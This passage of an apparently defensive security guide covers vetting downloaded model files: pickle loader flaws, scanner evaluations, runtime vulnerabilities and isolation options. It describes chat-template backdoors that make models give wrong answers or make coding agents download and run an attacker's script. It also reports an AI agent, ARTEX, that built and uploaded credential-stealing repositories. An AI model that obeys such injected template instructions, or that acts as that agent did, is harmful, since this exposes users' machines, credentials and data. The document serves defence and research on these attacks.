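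A different flaw, CVE-2026-24747, became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the loader did not properly check certain instructions that modify objects, or whether a file held as much data as it declared. A malicious file could use these gaps to corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw, which has a severity rating of 8.8. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation on 30 January, only three days after the disclosure.

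The safetensors library had a similar gap in 2023, when it did not check the declared sizes against the actual length of the file. The consequence was milder. If a file was too short, the program crashed, because the library is written in Rust, which stops a program that tries to read past the end of its data.

PyTorch 2.6.0 fixes the 2025 flaw but not the 2026 one, so a researcher who updated after the first warning may still be exposed. Operating system packages can also lag behind. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two of its releases, based on versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable. Researchers can confirm that they have version 2.10.0 or later by printing `torch.__version__` in the Python environment that will load the model.

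### A separate approved list for each library

PyTorch applies one approved list to every model unless the user changes it, which is why it rejects all flair models. Kellas and colleagues built a research tool, PickleBall, that makes a separate list for each library:

1. The user tells PickleBall which library the model comes from and what class of object the file should produce.
2. PickleBall analyses the library's source code, without looking at the model file, to find the classes and functions needed to rebuild that object. It follows each class to the other classes it depends on until it finds no new ones.
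3. It produces a list of names that a file may import and a much shorter list of functions that a file may call.
4. A replacement for Python's pickle loader enforces both lists. If the file asks for an unlisted name, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it.

The placeholder compensates for gaps in the analysis. Twelve flair models referenced names that PickleBall had not predicted, but these names belonged to leftover training records, so the models worked without them.

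Kellas and colleagues tested the tool on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and correctly loaded 201 of the benign ones (79.8%). The weights-only loader also blocked all 84, but loaded only 157 benign models (62.3%). The whole difference comes from five libraries:

| Library | Benign models | Loaded by the weights-only loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
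|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

PickleBall would help flair users a lot, but most YOLOv11 models would still fail with it. Many of the YOLO failures occur because the files use inconsistent names for the library's own functions. For the 9-billion-parameter language model in the example, PickleBall may offer no advantage, since PyTorch's loader already handles most files that contain only weights.

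The weights-only loader failed on 37.7% of the benign models in this test, compared with 15.4% of repositories in the survey. The test deliberately included libraries with their own model classes, so it contained more difficult cases. The survey better estimates how often the loader will fail on a popular pickle-only repository.

PickleBall's perfect score against malicious files is limited evidence of its safety. Researchers had found 82 of the 84 files on Hugging Face, and the people who made those files had no reason to anticipate PickleBall. The weights-only loader got the same perfect score in 2025, when every released version still had the memory flaw that became public in January 2026. Tests on existing malware show that a loader stops today's common attacks, but they can easily miss a flaw in the loader itself.

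PickleBall also permits far more names than most models need. For YOLOv11 it allowed 1,816, although the test models used 63. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or the weights-only loader, but did not rule one out. The tool takes a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and adds about 2% to loading time, but the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis worked.

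### Which option to choose

If the fine-tune comes in both safetensors and pickle formats, the researcher should download only the safetensors weights and the small files needed to run the model. The option `use_safetensors=True` stops Transformers from falling back on a pickle file. GGUF is also a data-based format and suits runtimes such as llama.cpp, but its chat template and any extra data need separate checks.

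**Otherwise, convert the pickle file in a disposable environment.** This means a temporary system that holds no credentials or other work and that the researcher deletes afterwards. Conversion has to happen there because the converter must load the pickle file before it can write a safetensors one, so any malicious code gets its chance to run. The steps are as follows:

1. Copy the pickle file into the environment and load it with an up-to-date weights-only loader.
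2. Save the tensors as a safetensors file.
3. Copy out only that file and delete everything else.
4. Open the new file on the workstation with a current version of the official safetensors library.

The last step matters because malicious code in the pickle file could have changed the weights or written an invalid safetensors file. The official library will reject a malformed file, but it can't detect altered weights.

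Converting a checkpoint to safetensors works well when it contains only named tensors, as most language model checkpoints do. It is harder when the pickle file holds a complete Python object, as with many YOLO and flair models. Safetensors stores the object's tensors but not the object itself, so the researcher needs trusted code from the library to rebuild the rest.

Downloading a safetensors copy that somebody else has made saves this work but adds another party to trust, as a stranger's quantised copy does. Even an official conversion service can be vulnerable. The 2023 review had warned that Hugging Face's conversion script loaded pickle files without restriction, and Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and a confirmation message. In 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that a malicious model could take over the hosted service that used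 this script and alter other people's models as it converted them. The service's bot had made 42,657 contributions to repositories, and Google and Microsoft were among those that had accepted its changes. HiddenLayer did not report finding a model that an attacker had altered this way. Although safetensors is a safe format, it does not show whether converted weights still match the originals.

**If conversion isn't practical, the last option is an up-to-date restricted loader.** For most models this means PyTorch 2.10.0 or later with `weights_only` left on. This is riskier than conversion because it brings the stranger's pickle file onto the workstation, where a newly discovered flaw in the loader would put the keys and the dataset at risk. With conversion, the same flaw would affect only a temporary system. PyTorch's security policy, which Debian republishes, recommends running any untrusted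 model in an isolated environment and says that safetensors "gives the most safety" but is the most limited in what it supports.

If the restricted loader rejects the file, the error message normally names the blocked function, so the researcher can look up what it does and check whether the model's library needs it. They should not approve a function just to clear the error, particularly if it is a general-purpose one. Qin and colleagues note that some legitimate YOLO models depend on functions that an attacker could also misuse, so a function's name isn't enough to tell whether a file is safe. If the model loads only with the restriction turned off, the researcher should treat the file as a program written by a stranger and keep it in the disposable environment for as long as they use it.

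### What a safe format leaves open

Choosing safetensors avoids the risk of a pickle file running malicious code, but it doesn't protect against the repository's custom Python or flaws in the software that loads the files. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

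The format also does not limit the values of the weights. A file full of invalid numbers can load normally, and the conversion does not remove any backdoor.

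## Scanning model files before loading them

When a model is available only as a pickle file, the researcher can scan the file before loading it. A scanner reads the file's instructions without running them, so scanning a hostile file should not execute the code inside. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub's scanner uses a standard Python module to extract the names of the functions a file would import. Working out which of those functions are dangerous is harder.

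### How scanners judge a function

The simplest method is to check the file against a list of forbidden functions. ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, mainly works this way. It reads H5 and SavedModel files as well as pickle, according to Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) points out that a complete list would have to cover virtually every Python library.

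Fickling, Trail of Bits' scanner, has a list of allowed functions and flags everything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on the pickle files that users upload, has lists of both safe and unsafe functions and can also flag unknown ones. Hugging Face maintains its lists on a best-effort basis and warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof".

All of these tools judge a function by its name, which is often not enough. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. A YOLO image model may use it to fetch the method that runs the network, while an attacker may use it to reach a function that runs system commands. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) traces many false alarms to this problem. JFrog, whose scanner also runs on Hugging Face, found a harmless test file there whose name began with `THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN`. Other scanners had marked it unsafe because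 it used `getattr`.

The alternative is to analyse what the file does with each function. JFrog's scanner extracts any code it finds and looks for malicious use. DITTO, the research tool that Qin and colleagues published in October 2026, goes through four steps:

1. It starts the normal loading function, such as PyTorch's, so that it finds the same pickle instructions as a real load would. It intercepts them before they run.
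2. It carries out routine instructions, such as building a list, but replaces each risky import or call with a placeholder that records what would have happened.
3. It discards the records that have no bearing on the risky operations. For one malicious file, this cut 258 recorded steps to two, which showed the file importing Python's `eval` function and using it to run a string of code.
4. A language model reads the remaining steps and classifies the file as likely benign or likely malicious, with its reasons.

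DITTO takes about 4.2 seconds per file, compared with roughly 0.2 seconds for the other scanners. It unpacks the file with the real loading function, so the disposable environment is still the right place to run it.

### The October 2026 evaluation

Qin and colleagues tested the four scanners on 959 benign files and 92 malicious ones. They took 706 of the benign files from their own survey of Hugging Face and built nine of the malicious ones. The rest came from the collection Kellas and colleagues assembled to test PickleBall. Since a language model's answers can vary, they ran DITTO three times and averaged the results.

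| Scanner | Files it could read (of 1,051) | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

The percentages cover only the files that each scanner could read, so PickleScan's 0% excludes seven malicious files that it failed to scan. Of the survey's 706 benign files, PickleScan read 697 and flagged 177 of them, a false-positive rate of 25.4%.

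Fickling's 99.5% conflicts with Trail of Bits' own test, in which the tool passed 99% of safe files and caught every malicious one, because the two tests used different allowlists. Qin and colleagues used the default, which allows little beyond a few built-in Python types. Trail of Bits used a longer list it had built from 3,000 pickle files in popular repositories. Users have to switch that list on, and Fickling then works as a restricted loader. Trail of Bits also made its malicious files by inserting code into clean ones, so the perfect detection score is weak evidence of how well Fickling catches malware that other people write.

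False-positive rates for the other scanners also vary widely between studies. Ohayon and colleagues found that PickleScan flagged about 7% of the benign files in the PickleBall collection but all 648 in their own set. PickleScan missed about 3% of the malicious files in each set. They also found that ModelScan flagged every benign file in both sets. Qin and colleagues tested almost the same PickleBall files along with others, yet ModelScan flagged only 4.9% of the benign files it could read. The choice of files can't explain that difference, so the two teams probably ran ModelScan or interpreted its output differently.

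DITTO's results depend heavily on its language model. The main test used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When Qin and colleagues substituted Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no errors. With GPT-4.1 nano, it raised only three false alarms but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Those 24 were demonstrations that did nothing destructive, such as printing a message, which may be why the model missed them. A scanner should still catch them, since an attacker could use the same method to run a destructive command. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO caught the one such attack that Qin and colleagues describe, but they don't rule out that a more sophisticated one would work.

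### What zero misses in 92 files can show

Suppose DITTO really misses a fraction *p* of all malicious files, and the 92 in the test are a random sample of them. The chance that it misses none of the 92 is then (1 − *p*)^92:

- If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 40%.
- If *p* is 3%, the chance is about 6%.
- If *p* is 5%, the chance is about 1%.

A perfect score is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. By the usual statistical convention, the test rules out only miss rates above 3.2%, which would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. For zero errors in *n* trials, this limit is approximately 3/*n*, which here gives 3.3%. Repeating the test three times does not lower the limit, because the files were the same each time.

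Even the 3% figure is optimistic, because the 92 files are not a random sample of future attacks. Most of them are older than the tool, as in PickleBall's test.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a lab scans 10,000 files and one is malicious. This assumed rate is close to the one in 7,700 that Zhao and colleagues measured. Düzgün's scan found five malicious models in 3,273,389 repositories, which would make the rate far lower.

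Suppose one file in a set of 10,000 is malicious. A scanner with a false-positive rate of 0.7% flags about 70 of the 9,999 benign files. If it also catches the malicious one, only about one flag in 71 is correct. A scanner with a rate of 25.4% flags about 2,540 benign files to catch the same malicious one. If a person needs ten minutes to review each flagged file, the first scanner creates about 12 hours of work and the second more than 420.

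A scanner's flag is more likely to be correct if there is already reason to suspect the file. Suppose a new account is imitating a famous laboratory, and the researcher puts the chance that its file is malicious at one in ten. Of 10,000 such files, 1,000 would be malicious, and a scanner with a 0.7% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 63 of the other 9,000. If it caught all the malicious files, about 94% of its flags would be correct. A researcher should therefore take a flag on a file from a dubious source far more seriously than the same flag on a popular model.

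### Hugging Face's labels

Qin and colleagues also recorded how Hugging Face's pickle scanner had labelled the 10,125 suspected pickle files in their survey of recent, popular repositories:

| Hugging Face's label | Files |
|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 |
| Caution | 2,998 |
| Unsafe | 21 |
| No valid result | 1,266 |

The survey inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and concluded that every one was benign. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used `getattr` for ordinary purposes. The most popular had about 600,000 downloads a month. JFrog had earlier found that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" on the hub because of pickle scanning were false alarms. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but the newer result supports its claim. The "unsafe" label may be more accurate for obscure models, which the survey excluded by requiring more than 1,000 downloads a month.

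Of the files with no result, 685 were pickle files, and Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in those either. They did not inspect the "safe" and "caution" files by hand, so the survey can't show how many malicious files the hub's scanner missed.

Hugging Face combines the results of several scanners into one label by using the most severe result, Digregorio and colleagues found. The label therefore reflects a threat that only one scanner detects, but one scanner's false alarm is enough to flag a harmless file. The more serious problem is that a malicious file can be labeled "Safe" when no scanner supports its format. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two working exploits in such a format, and both received that label. Of the 53 practitioners they surveyed, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with scanners.

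Since October 2025 the hub has also shown results from VirusTotal, a service that pools many antivirus engines. VirusTotal (2025) announced that it was adding support for PickleScan and ModelScan, so two clean results on the same page may come from the same underlying tool. When Ohayon and colleagues looked up malicious pickle files by their digests, VirusTotal recognised fewer than 8% of them. A digest lookup can only find files that somebody has already submitted.

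Hugging Face's scanner, PickleScan, has also missed real malicious models. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two. Both connected to an outside server, though ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a technique than an active attack. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, Hugging Face quickly removed the models and improved PickleScan after ReversingLabs reported them. Researchers have continued to find malicious files that scanners miss.

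### What to do with each result

A file without a scan label may still be in the queue, or its scan may have failed, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Scans can take a few minutes. If no result appears, the researcher can download the file into the disposable environment without loading it and run `picklescan --path` followed by the folder's name. The tool's PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, lists three exit codes: 0 for no malware found, 1 for malware found and 2 for a failed scan. A script that checks only for code 1 will treat a failed scan as a clean one. If the scan keeps failing, the file should stay in the disposable environment.

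If the scanner marks a file **unsafe**, the researcher should not load it on the workstation, even though the alarm is probably false. Losing the cluster key is usually much worse than giving up one file. The researcher should first look for a safetensors version or another suitable model. If neither exists, the scanner's report may show whether the alarm is false. JFrog's reports include the extracted code, so a reader can see whether `getattr` fetches part of the model or something that runs system commands. If the code runs commands or contacts a server without a good reason, the researcher should delete the file and report it to the hub.

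A **Caution** label is weak evidence of an attack because about 30% of the files in the survey had it. Hugging Face lists a pickle file's imports beside it and highlights the suspicious ones. Kellas and colleagues cleared one popular flair model by reviewing its operations and then reading the library's source code to confirm that it needed them. They considered this too much work for every user to repeat. Converting the file in the disposable environment with an up-to-date restricted loader is usually quicker.

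If a scan reports a file as clean, the researcher should check that the scanner supports the file's format and that the result belongs to the pinned commit, because the hub scans again whenever the repository changes. A clean result makes common malware less likely but doesn't make an unrestricted pickle loader safe, so the researcher should still convert the file or use a restricted loader.

A clean scan of a pickle file also doesn't cover the rest of the repository. For instance, the fake Llama fine-tune that ThreatRoundup described had its malicious code in separate Python files. Python files, settings, chat templates and GGUF files need their own inspection, and backdoors need different tests.

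## Checking the code, settings and chat template that come with the weights

A repository with harmless weights can still be dangerous, because an attacker can tamper with its settings, chat template or Python files instead. The files a researcher needs to read are usually short, and most of them should closely match the base model's, so the researcher can compare the two.

### Custom model code

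When a model needs Python code that Transformers doesn't include, the `auto_map` field in its `config.json` lists the Python files that define the model. Setting `trust_remote_code=True` makes Transformers import those files, which runs them.

The credential-stealing repositories that JFrog found on 24 November 2026 relied mainly on custom Python code. A new account published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, whose `auto_map` pointed to Python that collected access tokens and environment variables. ThreatRoundup reports that the attacker also put the code in two pickle files and tried to run commands through the chat template. By default, current versions of Transformers don't run the Python without permission and process templates in a sandbox, and PyTorch's weights-only loader rejects the pickle files. But some inference servers process templates without a sandbox, so the template's commands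 could have run there.

JFrog has high confidence that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, an offensive security tool running on GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the agent's own machine and published its API key and database password. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

The code sent stolen data to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. A lab that blocks unfamiliar websites but allows Hugging Face would not have stopped this, so ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but not publish to it.

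The agent then published nine malformed repositories to test a tokenizer loader. Next it published mistral-7b-utterance, the model with no weights, which contained nothing for a pickle scanner to detect. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day.

The file list alone would have exposed both models, since one had no weights and the other had custom Python that a Llama fine-tune shouldn't need.

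Some new architectures need custom code, and the researcher should read this Python at a fixed commit and load that same commit. Model code mostly defines layers and does arithmetic on tensors. It rarely needs to contact a server, start another program, read environment variables or decode a long block of unreadable text. If the Python is in a different repository from the weights, `revision` does not pin it, so the researcher must also set `code_revision`. Even a careful reader can miss something, so code from a stranger should still run in an isolated environment.

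### What a chat template can do

Safetensors repositories and GGUF files both come with chat templates, so choosing safetensors does not protect against a malicious template. A GGUF file stores its template in the `tokenizer.chat_template` metadata field.

Chat templates are programs with conditions and loops, and they often add text to the prompt. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* says that templates in a GGUF file can contain system prompts, instructions for using tools and the opening words of a reply, among other things. A malicious template uses the same features to add an instruction that never appears in the chat window. For example, when a user asks for a summary of a paper, the model might also receive a hidden instruction to recommend a particular website. The model cannot distinguish that instruction from one written by the person running it.

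A sandbox can stop a chat template from running commands on the machine, but it can't stop the template from adding malicious instructions to the prompt, because templates normally add text. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described this method in July 2025.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well it works. They tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and changed nothing but the template. When a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message, the altered template added an instruction to give wrong but plausible answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each condition:

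| Model family | Accuracy with the original template | Accuracy with the altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Aya Expanse | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Phi | 88.6% | 19.5% |
| All 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

Accuracy changed by only 1.7 percentage points on average with either the trigger phrase or the altered template alone, so an ordinary benchmark score would look normal. In a separate test, the hidden instruction made models add an attacker's web address to about 90% of their replies, and they never did so without the trigger.

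Switching runtimes doesn't help. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on three models with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and success rates differed from llama.cpp's by less than 5% on average. All four process the template before the model receives the conversation.

The attack also worked on agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and office work. With the trigger present, the altered template made GPT-OSS-20B carry out the attacker's task 68.9% of the time, Mistral-8B 60.9% and Qwen3-8B 19.2%. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B, the model's reasoning either covered only the user's task or used up the token limit, so its lower rate does not reflect deliberate refusal.

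On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, so the paper's abstract is slightly too strong in describing the attack as bypassing every defence the benchmarks offered. But with that defence in place, the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks, which made the defence useless in practice.

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face. They show that the completed scan of one, a version of Phi-4, gave no warnings. The hub's scanners look for malware and dangerous code, and the altered template contained neither.

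### How a GGUF file is laid out

A GGUF file can hide more than a template. Its parts come in a fixed order:

1. A short header.
2. The metadata, which includes the settings, the tokenizer and usually the chat template.
3. A table that gives each tensor's name, shape, number type and position.
4. A little padding.
5. The weights.

Runtimes such as llama.cpp read only the byte ranges that the header and table point to, so they ignore anything after the last tensor. The safetensors library, by contrast, rejects a file with extra data.

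A researcher can find extra data by comparing the file's length with the position where its last tensor ends. Suppose the weights in a compressed 9-billion-parameter model begin at byte 6,000,000 of the file. The last tensor starts 5,000,000,000 bytes after that and is 200,000,000 bytes long, so the model's data ends at byte 5,206,000,000. If the file is 5,217,470,000 bytes long, the last 11.47 megabytes are data that no runtime will read. That is too much to be harmless padding, which may add a few bytes at the end, but it is only about 0.2% of the file, too little to notice from the size on the model's page.

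### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's security project, Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Of these, 226,310 had GGUF files, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). The scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). It found five malicious models, all GGUF, from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November.

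An account called Mir2k published two of the five. On 22 November it created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected to appear soon. The other two offered "uncensored" models and were downloaded 1,946 times in total. Each GGUF file contained an 11.47-megabyte Windows program after the last tensor. The program steals browser passwords, records keystrokes and the webcam, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle.

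The account Mir2k uploaded both models with clean templates, on 22 and 24 November. On 26 November it replaced them with templates that told the model to begin every reply with a command. If the user ran that command, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. Loading the model or chatting with it did not run the program. Anyone who downloaded the files before 26 November has the program but not the template that tells the model to give the command.

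The account timdedid targeted coding agents with three identical copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which were advertised to people who work in security and had 482 downloads. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the chat template added a false system instruction for any agent with access to PowerShell, the Windows command line, to download a script and run it in a hidden window. KIberblick points out that this works only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

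While these files were online, antivirus engines and pickle scanners did not flag any of them. Hugging Face's documentation limits its malware scan to files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick, so the scan would not cover most GGUF versions of a 9-billion-parameter model.

#### How common these files are

Five malicious repositories out of 226,310 is about 1 in 45,000. This rate is a minimum because the scan covered one hub on one day and missed anything that Hugging Face or the publisher had already removed. It looked for suspicious templates and hidden data, so it could not find backdoors in the weights. Fogel and colleagues also warn that an attacker who expects such a scan can disguise a template to avoid it.

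Another audit, *Canary*, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models, or about 1 in 7,700, with no false positives. The project is little known, and its count may include demonstrations that Düzgün would not have called malicious. Still, its rate is almost six times the 1-in-45,000 figure, so that figure probably depends a lot on what the scanner looked for.

The risk is also uneven. All five malicious models in Düzgün's scan were advertised as uncensored or as having their refusals removed. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models with tags of this kind in July. If that number was about the same in November, the rate among them would be closer to 1 in 1,300. This estimate is rough because the total has probably grown and the malicious models may not have had the same tags. But a safety researcher who studies such models should not rely on the average for the whole hub.

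#### Where the copies are now

Faisal reports that the five models had been downloaded 2,807 times by the time Hugging Face disabled them. Düzgün's article acknowledges that the "2400+ victims" in its headline are downloads, not people.

The copy KIberblick found in Ollama's library on 29 November was the timdedid model, listed as `timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber`. Düzgün's total does not include its 173 downloads. Disabling a repository also does not remove copies that people have already saved.

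### Flaws in the runtime

Fixes for runtime flaws can reach users slowly. Hugging Face fixed the `config.json` flaw in Transformers on 4 March 2026, before Pluto Security disclosed it in June. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* found that affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after the fix.

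Pluto Security also counted 232 million downloads of affected versions before the fix, a number eSecurity Planet repeated. Far fewer machines were at risk, because the optional kernels package was downloaded only about 1.7 million times in that period.

Vulnerability records list several recent flaws in llama.cpp. A malicious GGUF file can trigger the flaws described in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-27940*. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-43629* concerns saved session files. The newest flaw, described in ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), affects an optional server that splits a model across several machines. It was fixed on 24 November, according to Faisal's *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026). Ferris's *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (2026) describes a vLLM flaw that lets an outsider exhaust the server's memory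 but not run code.

| Software | Flaw | How an attacker reaches it | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | CVE-2026-4372 | Settings file | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with kernels | 5.3.0 |
| Transformers | CVE-2026-5241 | Settings file for one type of model | 5.2.0 | No version listed |
| llama.cpp | CVE-2026-33298 | GGUF file | Before b7824 | b7824 |
| llama.cpp | CVE-2026-27940 | GGUF file | Before b8146 | b8146 |
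| llama.cpp | CVE-2026-43629 | Saved session file | b4882 to b9058 | After b9058 |
| llama.cpp | CVE-2026-137567 | Network | b11450 to b12657 | b12658 |
| llama-cpp-python | CVE-2024-34359 | Template in a GGUF file | Before 0.2.72 | 0.2.72 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-116177 | Network | 0.10.2 to 0.24.x | 0.25.0 |

Researchers should install a version of Transformers later than 5.8.1. Versions up to that one have the flaw that CERT/CC described, in which the library saved a stranger's Python code to disk before prompting the user for permission. Version 5.3.0 fixes the June flaw but not this one.

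Build b12658 of llama.cpp is later than every affected build in the table, but it may not fix everything. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) describes another flaw in the optional server, and the public report of that flaw closed automatically because nobody responded. A researcher who uses one workstation doesn't need the server and should leave it off.

JFrog lists old versions of llama-cpp-python as the only publicly known case in which a GGUF file's template could run code on the machine, and says Ollama is unaffected. But Ollama and LM Studio include their own copies of llama.cpp's code, so each program needs its own update even if llama.cpp is already up to date.

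### Checking the fine-tune

The researcher in the example can do all of this in the disposable environment, before the model reaches the workstation:

1. Update the runtime first, since a malicious file can exploit an old version as soon as it opens the file.
2. List every file at the pinned commit. A safetensors fine-tune needs its weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template. It does not need an installation script, a Windows program or a pickle file, so the researcher should not download any of these.
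3. Leave `trust_remote_code` off and search `config.json` for `auto_map`. Transformers already supports the 9-billion-parameter base model, so the fine-tune should load without custom Python. If it doesn't, the researcher should find out why before changing the option.
4. Compare `config.json` with the base model's. The number of layers and their sizes should normally be the same. Any new field that names another repository needs an explanation, although some files use one only to record which base model they came from.
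5. Compare the chat template with the one in the original developer's repository.
6. If there is a GGUF file, check it for data after the last tensor.

Researchers should extract the chat template from the downloaded file and inspect that copy. Pillar Security warned that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a different one. Some models also have a separate template for tool use, which needs the same check.

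Comparing the two templates with a tool such as `diff` is more reliable than reading a template from start to finish, because the malicious addition in Fogel and colleagues' tests was under ten lines and a template can have hundreds. Comparing the templates' text is also better than comparing their output on a test conversation, because the output is identical unless the conversation includes the trigger.

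A chat template may differ from the original developer's for harmless reasons. Fogel and colleagues note that organisations often change templates to add their own system prompts or safety rules, and a fine-tune may have learned a slightly different conversation format. If the changes are harmless or hard to interpret, the simplest solution is to use the original developer's template. llama.cpp's `--chat-template-file` option loads a template from a separate file instead of the one in the GGUF file. If the replies then become much worse, the fine-tune may need its own format, and the researcher will have to read each changed line.

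If a line in the chat template adds an instruction to run a command whenever the user's message contains some ordinary phrase, the researcher should discard the whole model. Replacing the template would remove that instruction, but whoever supplied the template also supplied the weights, and nobody can check those by reading them line by line.

For step 6, Düzgün released an open-source tool, gguf-radar, which checks templates and extra data without running the model. It can also rebuild the file without the extra data, leaving the weights unchanged. KIberblick had not tested the tool, which first appeared on 27 November, and recommends reading its code and running it in isolation. A rebuilt file has a new digest, which the researcher should record.

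If the researcher makes the coding agent's GGUF file locally from the checked safetensors weights, the file will contain the chat template they chose and should have no hidden data at the end.

KIberblick advises researchers who have used one of the malicious models to stop running it, keep the file as evidence, and check the agent's command history. If there are signs that the program ran, they should disconnect the computer and change passwords and tokens from a different machine.

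## Isolating the machine that runs the model

Checking the files makes it less likely that a malicious one reaches the runtime, but it can't rule out an attack that exploits an unreported flaw. Isolating the process that reads the files and computes the replies limits what the attacker's code can reach if such an attack succeeds. A model with tool access also needs a separate environment for its tools.

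Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* explains how Chrome's "rule of 2" applies to models. The rule forbids code from combining a memory-unsafe language with untrusted input and high privileges. Programs that run models are mostly written in memory-unsafe languages, in which a bug can let an attacker take over the program through a malformed file. llama.cpp is written in C++, which is one of these languages, and the fine-tune comes from a stranger, so the process that loads it should have as few privileges as possible. Chromium exempts models whose origin it can verify, but the researcher can't verify where this fine-tune came from.

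### Five levels of isolation

Isolation options differ in how much of the host (the machine's normal operating system) they share with the model's process. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A program that exploits a kernel flaw can often get around every other restriction.

| Level | What it still shares with the host | Speed and effort | Who can use it |
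|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Kernel, GPU driver, network, and any file the account may read | No slowdown, minutes to set up | Anyone on Linux, Windows or a Mac; on a cluster, only administrators can add accounts |
| Container | Kernel, GPU driver, and the folders and network the user allows | Almost no slowdown on Linux, perhaps an hour to set up | Linux; Windows and Macs through a Linux virtual machine; most clusters |
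| Container with its own kernel layer | GPU driver, a small part of the kernel, and the folders and network the user allows | Near-normal GPU speed, but some programs fail | Linux; clusters whose administrators install it |
| Virtual machine with its own GPU | The software that runs it, and the folders and network the user allows | Some slowdown, a spare GPU and hours of set-up | Mainly Linux PCs with NVIDIA cards; some clusters |
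| Separate computer | The network, and any disks that people carry across | No slowdown, but the price of a second machine | Anyone who has one |

#### Accounts and containers

Running the model under a separate user account keeps its process out of the researcher's home directory, provided that other accounts can't read that directory. Some Linux systems let other accounts read home directories by default, so the permissions are worth checking. The new account should not belong to the administrators' group or to Linux's `docker` group, whose members can in effect take over the machine. The account can still open network connections, so malware running under it can send out any data it can read.

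A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but it shares the host's kernel. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Kata Containers* describes that shared kernel as a potential vulnerability. A rootless container, which an ordinary user starts without administrator rights, reduces the damage because code that escapes from it should get only that user's rights, unless it also exploits the kernel. If the researcher starts the container from their everyday account, those rights include reading the cluster key and the dataset, so it is better to start it from the separate account.

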